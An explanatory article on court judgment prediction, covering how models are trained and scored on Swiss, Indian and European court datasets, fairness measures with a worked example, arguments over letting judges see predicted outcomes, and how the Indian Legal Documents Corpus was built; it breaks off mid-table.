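# Court judgment prediction: whether it can assist judges without displacing them, and its risks of bias

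## What court judgment prediction is and how its bias is measured

Court judgment prediction, which many papers call legal judgment prediction, uses a machine-learning model to output the likely decision in a court case. Developers train the model on the text of decided cases, then test it on other decided cases that were not in the training set. Most developers offer these models as an aid. Exploration Lab's *Court Judgment Prediction with Explanation (CJPE)*, the web page for a task built on some 35,000 judgments of the Supreme Court of India, states that the aim is to help human judges, not replace them. Whether a system meets that aim depends on what text the model receives and how a judge uses the output. A model trained on old judgments may also repeat whatever was unfair in them.

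In 1897, long before the technology existed, the American jurist Oliver Wendell Holmes described law itself as a prediction of how courts will behave, according to *Bringing order into the realm of Transformer-based language models* (Greco and Tagarelli, 2023), a survey of language models in law. *AR-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark for finding errors in judgments, dates the first statistical attempts to 1963. In 2016 Nikolaos Aletras and colleagues trained a classifier on word patterns from 584 cases of the European Court of Human Rights, and by 2018 Chinese researchers had a dataset of more than 2.6 million criminal cases. Developers now either train a large language model further on legal text or prompt one to reason by legal syllogism, from rule and facts to conclusion. *Large Language Models Meet Legal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) illustrates both approaches.

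### From case file to predicted outcome

Systems differ in what they take as input, and this largely determines how useful their predictions are. A Swiss judgment has an introduction naming the judges and parties, a statement of facts, the court's legal reasoning, and the ruling. In *Swiss-Judgment-Prediction*, Niklaus, Chalkidis and Stürmer (2021) gave their models only the facts from about 85,000 cases of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court. Court clerks had told them that the facts take roughly 10% of the time spent drafting a decision and the reasoning 85%, though in penal law the facts take 45% and the reasoning 50%. A model that needs the reasoning as input can therefore make a prediction only when the decision is almost fully drafted.

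*The CLC-UKET Dataset* (2024), which covers British employment tribunals, pairs the facts with the claimant's claims. The Indian task uses most of the judgment but cuts off the ending. This risks outcome leakage, where the input contains text that reveals the decision or that the judge wrote after reaching it. A facts-only input can also reflect the decision. Niklaus and colleagues note that Swiss courts draft the facts together with the reasoning and often word them to support it.

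The model predicts a label, which for an appeal court is usually "allowed" or "dismissed". For the European Court of Human Rights, it is the article of the Convention that a state violated, if any. In Chinese criminal datasets, the labels are the charge, the relevant law and the prison term. *HLDC* (2022), a corpus of more than 900,000 Hindi legal documents, includes a bail prediction task. Labels nearly always simplify what the court did. The Swiss court's decisions originally had six labels. The researchers removed appeals that the court had rejected on formal grounds or written off as moot, and those with a mixed result on the main request, which cut the corpus from about 141,000 decisions to 85,000. They also counted partial wins as wins, so a prediction of "approval" can mean that the appellant would get only part of what they asked for.

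During training, software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model turns them into numbers and outputs a probability for each label. When the most probable label is wrong, the training procedure adjusts the model's internal weights, and it repeats this over the whole training set. BERT, the language model behind much of this work, accepts only 512 tokens, but the average French-language statement of facts in the Swiss corpus has 850. The best Swiss model processed four segments of 512 tokens separately and passed the results to a second network that combined them. The researchers then tested it on decisions from 2017 to 2020, all later than the training cases.

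### Why 78% can be good or bad

Accuracy is the share of predictions that match what the court decided. It means little without the base rate, the share of cases that end a given way. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, gives the example of a population in which fewer than 5% of arrested people reoffend. A model that never predicts reoffending would be right more than 95% of the time there, but it would be useless because it would miss everyone who reoffends.

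The Swiss results show the same thing with real cases. The court dismissed about 80% of the German-language appeals in the test set, so a rule that always predicts "dismissed" is 80.3% accurate. The best model was less accurate, at 77.1%.

Macro F1 is the usual remedy. For each outcome, precision is the share of predictions of that outcome that are right, and recall is the share of cases with that outcome that the model finds. F1 combines them:

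F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for all outcomes, so a rare outcome counts as much as a common one. The rule that always predicts "dismissed" has a precision of 80.3% and a recall of 100% on dismissals, which gives an F1 of 89%, but its F1 on approvals is zero. Its macro F1 is therefore 44.5%, compared with 68.5% for the best model. The model makes more mistakes overall than the rule, but it identifies some of the successful appeals, which are the ones a court would want to find. *Towards Explainability and Fairness in Swiss Judgement Prediction* (2024) later reported higher best scores on the same test set, between 70.6% and 71.8% depending on the language.

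The first models for the Indian corpus reached 78% accuracy. That is a real gain over guessing, which scores about 50% because the Indian test set is split evenly between the two outcomes. The same accuracy would be a poor result on the Swiss test set. *Falkor-IRAC* (2026) reports an F1 of about 90% for INLegalLlama, a newer model trained further on Indian legal documents. Comparing this with the older figure is fair only if the two tests have the same mix of outcomes and use the same kind of F1.

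Averages also hide differences between kinds of case. On Swiss appeals in German, the best model's macro F1 was 82.6% for penal law but 53.7% for public law, although the approval rates were almost the same. Random guessing in proportion to the base rate scores 50%, so a judge hearing public-law appeals would learn almost nothing from the model's predictions.

### Who uses a prediction, and for what

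A lawyer can use a prediction to find the weak points in an argument or to decide whether to settle. A litigant who cannot afford a lawyer can get a rough idea of their chances, and researchers can study which features of a case are associated with which result. In these uses, the court normally decides without knowing what the model predicted. A judge's use differs because the prediction becomes part of how the case is decided. Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan make a similar distinction in *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (2024). They would accept a well-tested system that shows which properties of a legal brief are associated with poor outcomes, but not one that makes decisions or gives a decision-maker final recommendations.

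Predictions might help a judge in several ways. One is as a second opinion, which the judge compares with a view already formed. Another is triage, where predictions are used to order the queue of cases, which Niklaus and colleagues suggest as a way to cut backlogs. Triage leaves the merits to the judge, although an appeal that the model rates as hopeless may wait longer. A third is a consistency check, which flags a draft decision that departs from how courts decided similar cases. Bex and Prakken, in *Can Predictive Justice Improve the Predictability and Consistency of Judicial Decision-Making?* (2021), doubt that the prediction alone gives a judge any useful information about an individual case, and think that any such information lies in the explanation. The Indian task does require an explanation, consisting of the sentences in the document that led to the predicted result.

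A prediction system assists a judge who makes the decision, answers for it, and can depart from the system's output without penalty. It displaces the judge if the decision passes to the system, either formally or because the judge in practice follows the output. The same software can do either. Showing the judge a prediction before they have read the file, or requiring them to justify every disagreement with it, moves toward displacement even if the judge formally has the last word. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking, can have the same effect without any rule. A model's predictive accuracy on a test set does not show how it will affect judges, so Dyevre and Shahvaroughi treat the two as separate questions.

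### Where bias enters

The first place to look for bias in court judgment prediction is the labels, which are judges' past rulings. If those judges treated one group's appeals more harshly, a model that matches their rulings perfectly will reproduce the harshness and still score 100% accuracy. Research on bail and parole usually predicts something that happens after the decision, such as a new arrest. Arrest records are also skewed, because they depend on where police look, but they are separate from the judge's own ruling.

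Groups that appear rarely in the data tend to get worse predictions. The Swiss corpus had 35,452 German training cases and 3,072 Italian ones, and in 2021 no model scored above 60% macro F1 on the Italian cases. By 2024 the best Italian score was about 71%, level with the other languages, so better methods can reduce this problem.

Anonymisation removes or masks names and other details that identify parties, judges or witnesses. Its main difficulty is proxies, which are details left in the text, such as a place, an occupation or a turn of phrase, that still reveal a hidden trait. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give the American examples of ZIP code and age, both of which correlate with race. The problem may not be limited to single words. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) cites research indicating that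 language models encode stereotypes about how warm or competent a group is, and that these stereotypes influence the output even where the text names no group.

Error rates can also differ between groups for reasons that nobody has identified. The Swiss models did better on appeals from some cantons than from others, and the pattern did not follow the number of cases from a canton or its dismissal rate. Niklaus and colleagues could not say whether the pattern was a coincidence or had social or economic causes.

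### Measuring it: a worked example

*FairLex* (2022) is a fairness benchmark built from European, American, Swiss and Chinese legal datasets. It compares a model's performance between groups defined by attributes such as gender, age and region. Such comparisons can use several measures, and an invented example shows how they differ. Suppose a model predicts the results of 200 appeals, 100 from each of two groups, and the court allowed 50 in each group.

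| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals | 100 | 100 |
| Appeals the court allowed | 50 | 50 |
| Appeals the model predicted would succeed | 60 | 45 |
| Correct predictions of success | 45 | 35 |
| Wrong predictions of success | 15 | 10 |

The model's accuracy is 80% for group A, 75% for group B and 77.5% overall, which would look respectable in a paper.

Demographic parity requires equal rates of favourable predictions across groups. The rates here are 0.60 and 0.45, a gap of 0.15.

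Equalised odds requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates across groups. The true positive rate is the share of allowed appeals that the model predicted would succeed. It is 45 of 50 (0.90) in group A and 35 of 50 (0.70) in group B, a gap of 0.20. The false positive rate is the share of dismissed appeals that the model wrongly predicted would succeed. It is 15 of 50 (0.30) in group A and 10 of 50 (0.20) in group B, a gap of 0.10. El Kacemi and colleagues report only the larger gap, which here is 0.20. Both kinds of error favour group A. The model wrongly predicted that 15 people in group B would lose their appeals, compared with 5 in group A.

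Bias is both more likely and harder to measure in small groups. With only 100 appeals per group, the gap of 0.15 has a standard error of about 0.07, so it is barely distinguishable from chance, and the false positive gap of 0.10 is not distinguishable from chance.

The measures can also conflict. Suppose instead that the court allowed 60 appeals from group A and 40 from group B. A flawless model would satisfy equalised odds but have a demographic parity gap of 0.20. An imperfect model with a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.2 in both groups would also satisfy equalised odds, but its favourable predictions would be less reliable for group B. It would predict success for 56 appeals in group A, of which 48 (86%) succeeded, and for 44 in group B, of which 32 (73%) succeeded. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi state the general result that, outside highly unusual circumstances, no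 model can satisfy every fairness measure when base rates differ. Someone therefore has to choose which measure matters for a given use.

In real court data it is often unclear who belongs to which group, so El Kacemi and colleagues sorted 1,000 European Court of Human Rights test cases by searching for keywords. Using 40 gender words, they put 931 documents in one group and 69 in the other; using ethnicity words, they put 136 in one and 864 in the other. For a standard legal language model, averaged over the seven Convention articles with enough cases, the demographic parity gap was 0.149 for gender and 0.119 for ethnicity, and the equalised odds gaps were 0.216 and 0.185. These gaps are not small, but the gender figures are shaky because one group had so few documents.

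Equalised odds is also limited here because the "true" outcome is only what the court decided. A model that exactly copied a prejudiced court's decisions would therefore have a gap of zero.

A counterfactual test avoids some of this by examining single cases. The tester changes only a name or other marker of identity in a case and sees whether the prediction changes. In the invented example, the tester would take the 100 files from group A, replace each name with one typical of group B, and run the model again. If the favourable predictions fell from 60 to 52, the change of names alone would have caused the drop. The tester should also count changes in each direction, because harm to some people and benefit to others can cancel out in the total.

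If the number stayed at 60 and no single prediction changed, the model would pass, but the gap of 0.15 between the groups would remain. The gap would come from something else in the files, a proxy or a real difference between the cases. A model always passes this test when the files are anonymised, because masking the names makes the original and swapped files identical. The prediction then cannot change, however the model uses the rest of the document.

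## The arguments for and against giving judges a predicted outcome

The case for showing judges a predicted outcome starts with the problems courts already have. In *The Promise of Machine Learning for the Courts of India*, Bhupatiraju, Chen and Joshi (2020) cite 19 judges per million people and 27 million pending cases, or roughly a thousand cases per judge. They argue that machine learning could help reduce this backlog, make judges more consistent and reveal when irrelevant factors influence decisions. They would not let it decide cases, and they do not recommend automating even bail applications.

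Bhupatiraju and colleagues' most specific proposal is a system that shows a judge a prediction of that judge's own decision. Developers would train it on the judge's earlier rulings, using only features that the law permits a judge to consider. The prediction would prompt a judge who was about to depart from it to think again. The system could also show how other judges would probably decide, or warn of a likely error. Bhupatiraju and colleagues concede that the judge may know something reliable that the model does not, in which case the suggestion would mislead the judge. They want randomised trials before any court adopts such a system.

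### Backlog and consistency

The backlog is real, but it is a weak argument for outcome prediction in particular. Bhupatiraju and colleagues give no measurement of time saved, and much of the work they describe is cleaning court data so that researchers can find out where delays arise. A judge who reads the whole file and also considers a prediction has more to do. The prediction saves the judge time only if the judge reads less because of it, which is a step toward displacement. Using predictions to decide the order in which cases are heard is a separate matter. Lord Sumption, a retired justice of the UK Supreme Court, expects ministers to be disappointed by the gains from AI in courts generally, according to Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges* (2026). A study could test the effect of predictions by recording the hours judges spend per case and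 the share of their rulings that higher courts overturn.

A better argument for giving judges a predicted outcome is that it could make their decisions more consistent. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) reports that judges often follow regular rules, but different judges follow different rules and reach different outcomes in similar cases. A litigant's result then depends partly on which judge hears the case. Valvoda, Thompson and colleagues (2023), in *The Ethics of Automating Legal Actors*, count consistency among the main benefits of language technology in law. They think the benefits are large enough that refusing the technology altogether could be a moral failure, like withholding a new medical treatment.

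Judges can agree with one another and still get the law wrong. *The Judge Variable* (2025) criticises research on judgment prediction for treating statistical uniformity as correct application of the law. Bex and Prakken point out that a court could get perfect uniformity by ordering every judge to obey the same model, but the judges would then all repeat the model's mistakes. Bex and Prakken also warn against simply assuming that judges are less consistent without software than with it.

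### Whether the evidence of irrelevant influences still stands

Bhupatiraju and colleagues list several improper influences on decisions in American courts, including the time of day, sports results, birthdays, approaching elections and the judge's own previous ruling. Some of the research behind such claims has since held up better than the rest.

The evidence that the time of day affects judges' decisions is doubtful. The best-known study, from 2011, covered 1,112 decisions by eight Israeli judges on requests for early release from prison. The share of favourable decisions fell from about 65% at the start of a session to almost zero just before a meal break. In *Beware the Lure of Narratives*, Chatziathanasiou (2022) questions the size of this "hungry judge" effect and the facts behind it, and sees signs that the correlation is spurious. He also objects to how writers on AI use the study,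 because almost any machine looks good compared with a judge whose decisions depend on hunger. He accepts that human bias may still be a valid argument for decision aids, but does not think this study supports it.

The evidence that weather affects judges is also too doubtful to justify redesigning a court. Bhupatiraju and colleagues suggest weather as an input for algorithms that detect bias, and in 2019 Heyes and Saberian reported that US immigration judges grant asylum less often on hot days. Spamann (2022), in *Comment on "Temperature and Decisions"*, found errors in their data. Correcting these cut the estimate by two-thirds and left it indistinguishable from zero, and extending the sample to 1990–2019 reversed its sign. In their reply, *Correction to Temperature and Decisions*, Heyes and Saberian maintain that their main results are qualitatively unchanged for the original period but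 acknowledge Spamann's finding about other years.

The evidence that a judge's previous ruling affects the next one is stronger. Asylum judges are about two percentage points more likely to refuse an applicant if they granted the previous case. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue, in *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, attribute this to a mistaken feeling that a run of similar decisions must be wrong. They cannot rule out a contrast effect, in which a case looks weaker because it follows a strong one. The distinction hardly matters here, since neither explanation is a lawful reason to refuse asylum.

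The best evidence from India is partly reassuring. *In-Group Bias in the Indian Judiciary* (Ash, Asher and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 5 million criminal cases from 2010 to 2018. Courts assigned cases to judges almost at random, so the researchers could test whether judges favour defendants of their own gender or religion. On average, they found effects very close to zero. Using shared surnames as a proxy for caste, they found some favouritism among people with rare names but little effect overall. This design cannot detect a bias that all judges share. If Hindu and Muslim judges were equally harsh toward Muslim defendants, the measured in-group bias would be zero.

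Another weakness of court records is that no two cases are alike. Spamann and Klöhn avoided this problem by asking 31 US federal judges to decide versions of the same war-crimes appeal. In some versions the defendant regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation, and in others he mocked the tribunal. The researchers also varied whether the precedent in the file favoured upholding or reversing the conviction. The defendant's character was legally irrelevant, but the judges ruled more often for the sympathetic defendant and gave the precedent less weight than the law requires. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) repeated the experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4o, whose rulings followed the precedent whether or not the defendant was sympathetic. Tests with many other language models produced largely similar results. Law students had decided much as GPT-4o did, so Posner and Saran hesitate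 to call the model a better judge.

Irrelevant influences on rulings do exist, although the most dramatic examples have the weakest support. It is less clear that the remedy is to give judges a prediction in each pending case. A two-point effect can't be seen in a single ruling, only across thousands of them, and a court that learns of it can retrain its judges or change how it schedules hearings. Justice N. V. Anjaria of India's Supreme Court made a similar distinction in September 2026, saying that AI could find patterns across hundreds of cases that people would miss, but could not decide what should happen in one of them (IANS, *AI can assist justice delivery, but cannot be decision-maker*, 2026). To justify giving judges predictions in pending cases, a court would need to show that an irrelevant influence exists among its own judges, and then that seeing predictions makes them less subject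 to it.

### A prediction is not a legal reason

A judge has to decide what the law requires, but a prediction reflects what courts have tended to do. In *On the relevance of algorithmic decision predictors for judicial decision making*, Bex and Prakken (2021) restate this common objection as an argument about probability. Suppose that 80% of a model's "dismissed" predictions on a test set were right. Bex and Prakken write this precision as Pr(X | "X"), where "X" is a prediction of decision X. If the model predicts that the current appeal will be dismissed, the judge might conclude that a competent colleague would have an 80% chance of dismissing it.

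That conclusion depends on several assumptions. The figure holds for future cases only if judges keep deciding on the same grounds, the mix of cases stays the same, and the model was right for the right reasons. It holds for this appeal only if nothing else the judge knows about the appeal matters, but the judge has read the file. Bex and Prakken compare the situation to an urn with 80% red balls and 20% blue ones. Someone who knows only this should expect a ball taken from the top to be red, but someone who also knows that the red balls went in first and that nobody shook the urn should expect blue.

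Bex and Prakken make the same point with clear and hard cases. A model might always be right in clear cases and often wrong in hard ones, without indicating which cases are which. The judge would have to study the case to find out, and would then no longer need the prediction. Many models do output a probability for the individual case, but Bex and Prakken reply that a model can assign a high probability to a wrong prediction. They also reject the comparison with medicine. A doctor and an algorithm that look for skin cancer are doing the same task, and a microscope can show whether either was right. A judge decides a case, whereas the model predicts the judge's decision, whether or not that decision is legally right.

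The urn example supports Bex and Prakken's argument a little less than they want. In the example, the extra fact all but settles the colour, whereas a judge who has read the file can still be quite unsure. A model's output might then contain information that the judge had missed, as a colleague's opinion might. Bex and Prakken answer that it is unclear how a judge should combine the prediction with the particulars of the case, and that a model working from word patterns cannot show whether its prediction has any legal basis. They would therefore have judges weigh only a system's legal explanation and ignore the fact that a model predicted the result.

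The best reply, which Bex and Prakken credit to the legal theorist Giovanni Sartor, is that judges could reasonably rely on the model if research showed that judges who always followed it made fewer mistakes overall than judges who studied every case. Banks reason this way when they lend, accepting that they will misjudge some customers in order to lose less money in total. Bex and Prakken agree that relying on such a model would be acceptable in principle if courts wanted the fewest errors in the long run. But they think most legal procedure aims to do justice in the case at hand. Changing that aim would be a matter of legal policy.

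Experiments could test the factual part of the dispute. Judges could decide the same case files with no aid, with a prediction, or with a legal explanation but no prediction. Legal experts could then grade the rulings without knowing which aid, if any, the judges had received. They could not grade the rulings by whether they matched the original court's, because that court may have been wrong. Bex and Prakken say that such studies are now rare. Dutch researchers ran several in the late 1980s and 1990s on software for officials who decided social benefit claims.

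### Rulings that follow predictions become training data

The models described so far learned from rulings that judges made unaided. If judges start to follow predictions, later models will learn from rulings that earlier models influenced. Bex and Prakken consider the extreme case in which every judge follows the model. Its accuracy then rises to 100%, and courts may come to treat the predicted result as legally correct even where nobody can justify it.

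The effect is similar but smaller when judges follow the predictions only some of the time. In a hypothetical group of 100 similar appeals, judges working alone would allow 30, so a model that predicts dismissal for all of them is 70% accurate. If judges adopt its prediction in half of the cases, chosen at random, they will allow about 15 appeals, and the model's accuracy will rise to about 85%. Neither the law nor the model has improved, and about 15 people have lost appeals they would otherwise have won. The next model will be trained on rulings that include fewer successful appeals.

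*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017) describes a better-known version of the problem. Police go where the software predicts crime and find crime there because that is where they are looking. The software then uses the new records to send them back to the same streets. The parallel with courts is imperfect because police data is missing crimes from places officers do not visit, whereas a court records a result in every case it decides. The distortion in court data would be in the results themselves.

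The stakes are higher in common-law countries, where a ruling can set a rule for later cases. Valvoda and colleagues argue that a model trained on past judgments cannot help develop the law as society changes. France's highest court for civil and criminal cases, the Cour de cassation, had a similar concern. According to *La transformation numérique de la justice* (2025), the court rejected any use of AI as a decision aid in its report on the technology, partly to avoid dependence and a freezing of case law. A model may also give too much weight to first-instance rulings because they greatly outnumber the leading judgments that should count for more.

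A defender of prediction can answer that precedent already binds judges to past practice, and that consistency requires some rigidity. Valvoda and colleagues also discuss a proposal to automate only the lowest courts, so that human judges would still develop the law on appeal. Both answers have some merit. But precedent comes with reasons, so a lawyer can argue that an earlier case was different, which is hard to do against a statistic about past outcomes. And appeal judges can correct only the rulings that somebody appeals.

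For courts, this objection still rests more on reasoning than on measurement. A court that adopted a model could measure the effect by withholding predictions in a random share of its cases. If over several years the two groups of cases came to differ in how often appeals succeeded, or in how often judges departed from earlier practice, the objection would be right. Developers could also train later models only on the cases decided without predictions. This would weaken the loop but not remove it, because judges who see predictions in some cases may still be influenced by them in others.

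### The duty to give reasons

Bex and Prakken object that a bare prediction gives the judge nothing to reason with. The Brazilian lawyer Northon Salomão De Oliveira goes further, in an article whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *De Oliveira on the AI Judge and the Future of Judicial Power* (2026). He argues that giving reasons is part of what makes a decision judicial. On this view, a court can bind the parties only if a human judge has written a justification for their case that the judge can defend and another court can review. A statistical output cannot supply this, however accurate, because a correlation across many cases is not a reason in any one of them. De Oliveira would allow software that supports a judge's decision and forbid software that replaces it, and his test is whether the decision still rests on the human's reasoning.

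Valvoda and colleagues give a more practical version of this argument, which is that people need to understand a ruling to challenge it. In the American case *State v. Loomis*, the defendant complained that he could not contest the scientific validity of a risk score used in his sentencing, because the software was a trade secret. The court rejected his argument because the data behind the score were publicly available. Valvoda and colleagues worry that courts in such cases have been so relaxed about hidden algorithms, which they attribute to the fact that a trial judge remains responsible for the decision.

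A judge who sees a prediction can still write the reasons for the decision. Language models can even help with the writing, since Posner and Saran found that they produce brief opinions that any lawyer would see as coherent. De Oliveira's requirement of human authorship rules out simply adopting such a text, but it allows judges to explain in their own words a result that a model also predicted. Those reasons may still be insincere, because a judge who has seen the prediction may defend a result that he or she would not otherwise have reached. Unaided judges can also give insincere reasons, since the federal judges who were influenced by sympathy could hardly have cited it as a legal ground.

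Lord Sumption thinks that "impression as well as moral and emotional response are important" in judging, and he counts empathy among a judge's most important qualities. An influence that seems irrelevant to someone designing a consistency tool may therefore seem to a judge like part of the job. Posner and Saran make much the same point when they say that whether GPT-4o judged well depends on old disputes about what judges are for.

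Experiments could test whether judges who see a prediction first write reasons that engage less with the losing side's arguments. They could also test Lord Sumption's prediction that people will accept an adverse decision less readily if it seems to come from a machine, by giving people the same adverse ruling with different accounts of who or what produced it. No experiment could settle the broader claim that human-authored reasons are essential to judicial power, because that is a claim about what a court is.

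### When the judge's review is only nominal

Most of these replies assume that judges are able and willing to disagree with the model, which Bex and Prakken doubt. They expect judges who must consult a model to feel an unjustified pressure to accept its answer, and to think less hard about the case as a result. Warning judges about the model's limitations may not help much. Chatziathanasiou cites an experiment by Engel and Grgić-Hlača in which such warnings had very little effect on over-reliance. *Towards a New Grammar of Reasoning for Artificial Legal Intelligence* (2026) makes the related point that a system without legal authority can still be an actor in practice.

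Valvoda and colleagues compare a judge who supervises a model to the driver of a partly self-driving car, who has to be ready to take over at any moment. Manufacturers usually deny responsibility for a crash when the car has only simple driver assistance, and usually accept it when the car is highly automated. Responsibility is least certain at the level in between, which is roughly where a judge supervising a model falls.

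Research on American pretrial and sentencing tools has so far found at most modest effects on judges' decisions, which does not suggest that judges follow the tools blindly. This also weakens the case for prediction, because a tool that changes few decisions cannot make them much more consistent. When judges see a prediction may matter more than how strongly they are warned against relying on it. If a judge records a provisional decision before seeing the prediction, the model cannot influence the first reading of the file, and the court has a record of any later change to the decision.

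The share of predictions that judges reject is a poor test of whether they really review them, because a careful judge would agree with a good model most of the time. A better test would be to give judges realistic but invented cases, some with deliberately wrong predictions, and compare how often they follow the right and wrong ones. If the two rates were close, judges would be reviewing the predictions in name only, whatever the rules required.

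### Who would give machines a larger role

In public statements, judges tend to accept some uses of AI but oppose letting it decide cases. US Chief Justice John Roberts predicted in 2023 that human judges "will be around for a while". The Ljubljana Statement, which a European judges' association presented in May 2025, calls AI an opportunity to improve the administration of justice but says it should never replace human judges. At the event where Justice Anjaria spoke, Chief Justice Sunita Agarwal of the Gujarat High Court asked for clear rules to separate the tasks open to AI from those reserved for human judgment. These statements don't settle the harder question of whether AI should be allowed to give judges a predicted outcome that they may reject.

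Some scholars have considered giving models a larger role. Posner and Saran started from the idea that language models might serve as cheap, accurate and tireless adjudicators if they performed like human judges, but their results left them unsure. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) proposes training a model on the precedents that a judge relied on and using it to check whether the ruling plausibly extends them. The model would then be used to audit the judge, which goes beyond offering a second opinion. Valvoda and colleagues describe bolder schemes, which they reject. In one, officials would set a goal such as cutting traffic accidents by 40%, and models would write and apply the rules to achieve it, with few opportunities for appeal.

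Some critics object to giving judges a predicted outcome, however good the models are. They argue that thousands of judges working separately can check one another, while a single system would concentrate their power and repeat any error in every court that used it. They would rather researchers built tools for lawyers, because lawyers do not make law, competing firms are less likely to depend on one model, and it is easier to tell whether an argument has persuaded a court than whether a judgment was just.

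### Whether researchers should build these systems at all

In 2019 Chen and colleagues published a model that predicted prison terms from Chinese court records. Leins, Lau and Baldwin (2020), in *Give Me Convenience and Give Her Death*, used it as a test case for whether some language-processing research should be off limits. The dataset left out defendants' first names but kept their surnames and other named entities, so a reader might identify people from small communities or ethnic minorities. Chen and colleagues reported no ethical review, and a conviction that a court later annulled could remain in the data as if it were sound.

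Leins and colleagues objected to the primary use of judgment prediction, which was to inform judges, more than to its potential misuse. They asked how much weight a judge should give to such a system and what biases it had learned, and raised the possibility that courts should not use algorithms at all where a person's freedom is at stake. They were less sure who should decide what researchers may publish, and doubted that it should be the field's main professional association. Their firmest recommendation was that papers introducing a dataset should document where it came from and whom it might harm.

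Tsarapatsanis and Aletras (2021), in *On the Ethical Limits of Natural Language Processing on Legal Text*, replied by defending academic freedom. Both had worked on the 2016 model of the European Court of Human Rights, so the debate concerned their own research. They argue for a presumption in favour of research, which critics can overcome only by showing a real probability of harm. The court records were already public, so in their view any intrusion on privacy came mainly from the courts that published them. They also question why researchers elsewhere should follow strict European ideas of data protection. Finally, they warn against moralism, by which they mean expecting researchers to do more than obey the law and minimal norms such as not harming others.

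Their argument is strongest on who bears the burden of proof and weakest on the facts. They call the chance of a harmful use in Chinese courts "almost completely theoretical", but admit that they are not experts on China. They also treat court use mostly as diverting academic work from its purpose. But Chen and colleagues had suggested that judges could use the model to check other judges' rulings, which is why Leins and colleagues described court use as a primary use.

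*The Law and NLP* (2023) considered automated judgments unlikely in the near future, if they came at all. It criticised judgment prediction, the most common task in the research it reviewed, for doing little to help practising lawyers. In December 2025, the Supreme Court of Korea adopted an AI roadmap that includes improving the sentencing system and assessing the risk of reoffending. The roadmap is not a working system, but it makes court use much harder to dismiss as theoretical. In *Governing adjudication with AI*, Choi and Oh (2026) reviewed the Korean research on judgment prediction that might inform the roadmap. They found no study by an engineer and a jurist together, and no legal or ethical study that had evaluated a Korean model.

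## The Indian Legal Documents Corpus: how it was built and what it hides

The Indian Legal Documents Corpus (ILDC) is a set of 34,816 judgments of the Supreme Court of India, each labelled with its result. Malik, Sanjay and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *ILDC for CJPE*, along with the prediction task described on Exploration Lab's web page. They attributed India's backlog partly to a shortage of competent judges, and thought that a system suggesting the outcome of a pending case could speed up the courts. They added that its suggestions would not be legally acceptable without an explanation.

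Many later studies depend on this corpus. According to *Falkor-IRAC*, it was still the standard benchmark for language processing on Indian law in May 2026. *Vichara* (2026), a system that predicts and explains the results of appeals, used 56 ILDC cases as one of its two tests. The makers of ILDC also took precautions against bias, so it is a good test of how much such precautions achieve.

### From published judgments to labelled documents

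Malik and colleagues used the website Indian Kanoon to collect all publicly available Supreme Court judgments from 1947 to April 2020. They left out the site's lower-court judgments because these have no common format and many may be in regional languages. Even the Supreme Court documents varied in layout and contained spelling mistakes.

The researchers used regular expressions, which are text search patterns, to remove opening details such as the case number, the dates and the judge's name. They also extracted the label from the closing section, where the court announces its decision, and then deleted that section. The label is 1 if the court allowed the appeal and 0 if it dismissed it. The paper gives no error rate for this step, so readers can't tell how many labels are wrong.

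Some documents decide several petitions at once. If the court allowed at least one of them, the label is 1, so an appellant who won one of five petitions counts the same as an appellant who won all five. The Swiss researchers similarly counted partial wins as wins. Predicting a separate result for each petition would be much harder, and Malik and colleagues left it for future work. They also made a smaller version of the corpus, limited to documents with a single petition or with the same result for every petition. It has 5,082 training documents, compared with 32,305 in the full version.

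The published figures do not fit this description. If the other 27,223 training documents all had mixed results, they would all be labelled 1, and about 90% of the full training set would count as allowed, but only 41.4% does. Nearly 15,800 of the extra documents must therefore be labelled 0, meaning the court allowed none of their petitions. By the paper's definition, those documents belong in the smaller version. The labels may still be correct, but readers cannot tell how many of the "allowed" ones stand for partial wins.

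### Why the split ignores time

The researchers split the corpus at random into 32,305 judgments for training, 994 for tuning the models and 1,517 for the final test. They required only that the tuning and test sets contain about as many allowed appeals as dismissed ones.

The researchers who built the corpus deliberately ignored the dates of the judgments. They wanted to find features that hold across different statutes, judges and periods, so that a system would work as well under the law of twenty years ago as under today's. They argued that Indian legislation was changing so fast that a system suited only to recent cases would be out of date before it could be widely used. They also thought that two judges of the same period can differ as much as two who sat decades apart.

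This is a reasonable aim, but a random split does not test it, because a model tested on a judgment from 1995 may have been trained on judgments from 1994 and 1996, by the same judges and about the same statute. A system in use always handles cases newer than its training data. To test whether a model stays accurate as the law changes, researchers could train it on judgments up to 2010, say, and test it on those of the following decade.

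A later judgment can also reveal the result of an earlier one. In one ILDC document from 1962, the court rules on a request to review its own earlier decision, and the text mentions that the court had allowed the earlier appeal. This document was in the test set, so models did not learn that result from it in training. But a random split can put other such documents in the training set and the decisions they discuss in the test set. Nobody has reported how much this raised the scores, and the effect may be small. Niklaus and colleagues avoided the problem with Swiss cases by testing only on years later than those in the training data.

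### How the best model makes a prediction

An average ILDC document has 3,231 tokens, far more than the 512 that BERT accepts. The best model in the paper therefore splits each document into chunks of 512 tokens, each overlapping the one before by 100, which gives about eight chunks for an average document. XLNet, a language model of the same general type as BERT, converts each chunk into a list of 768 numbers. A smaller network called a bidirectional gated recurrent unit (BiGRU) processes these lists in order, forwards and backwards, so it can take account of what comes before and after each chunk. The model then outputs the probability that the court allowed the appeal.

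This model was right in 77.8% of the test cases, which later papers round to 78%. Simple methods based on word counts did no better than guessing.

Before adding the second network, the researchers tested which part of a judgment was most useful. They trained BERT on different selections of 512 tokens and got these results:

| Text given to BERT | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| First 512 tokens | 57.7% |
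| 128 from the start, 256 from the middle, 128 from the end | 60.5% |
| 256 from the start, 256 from the end | 62.1% |
| 256 from the middle, 256 from the end | 63.7% |
| Last 512 tokens | 67.2% |

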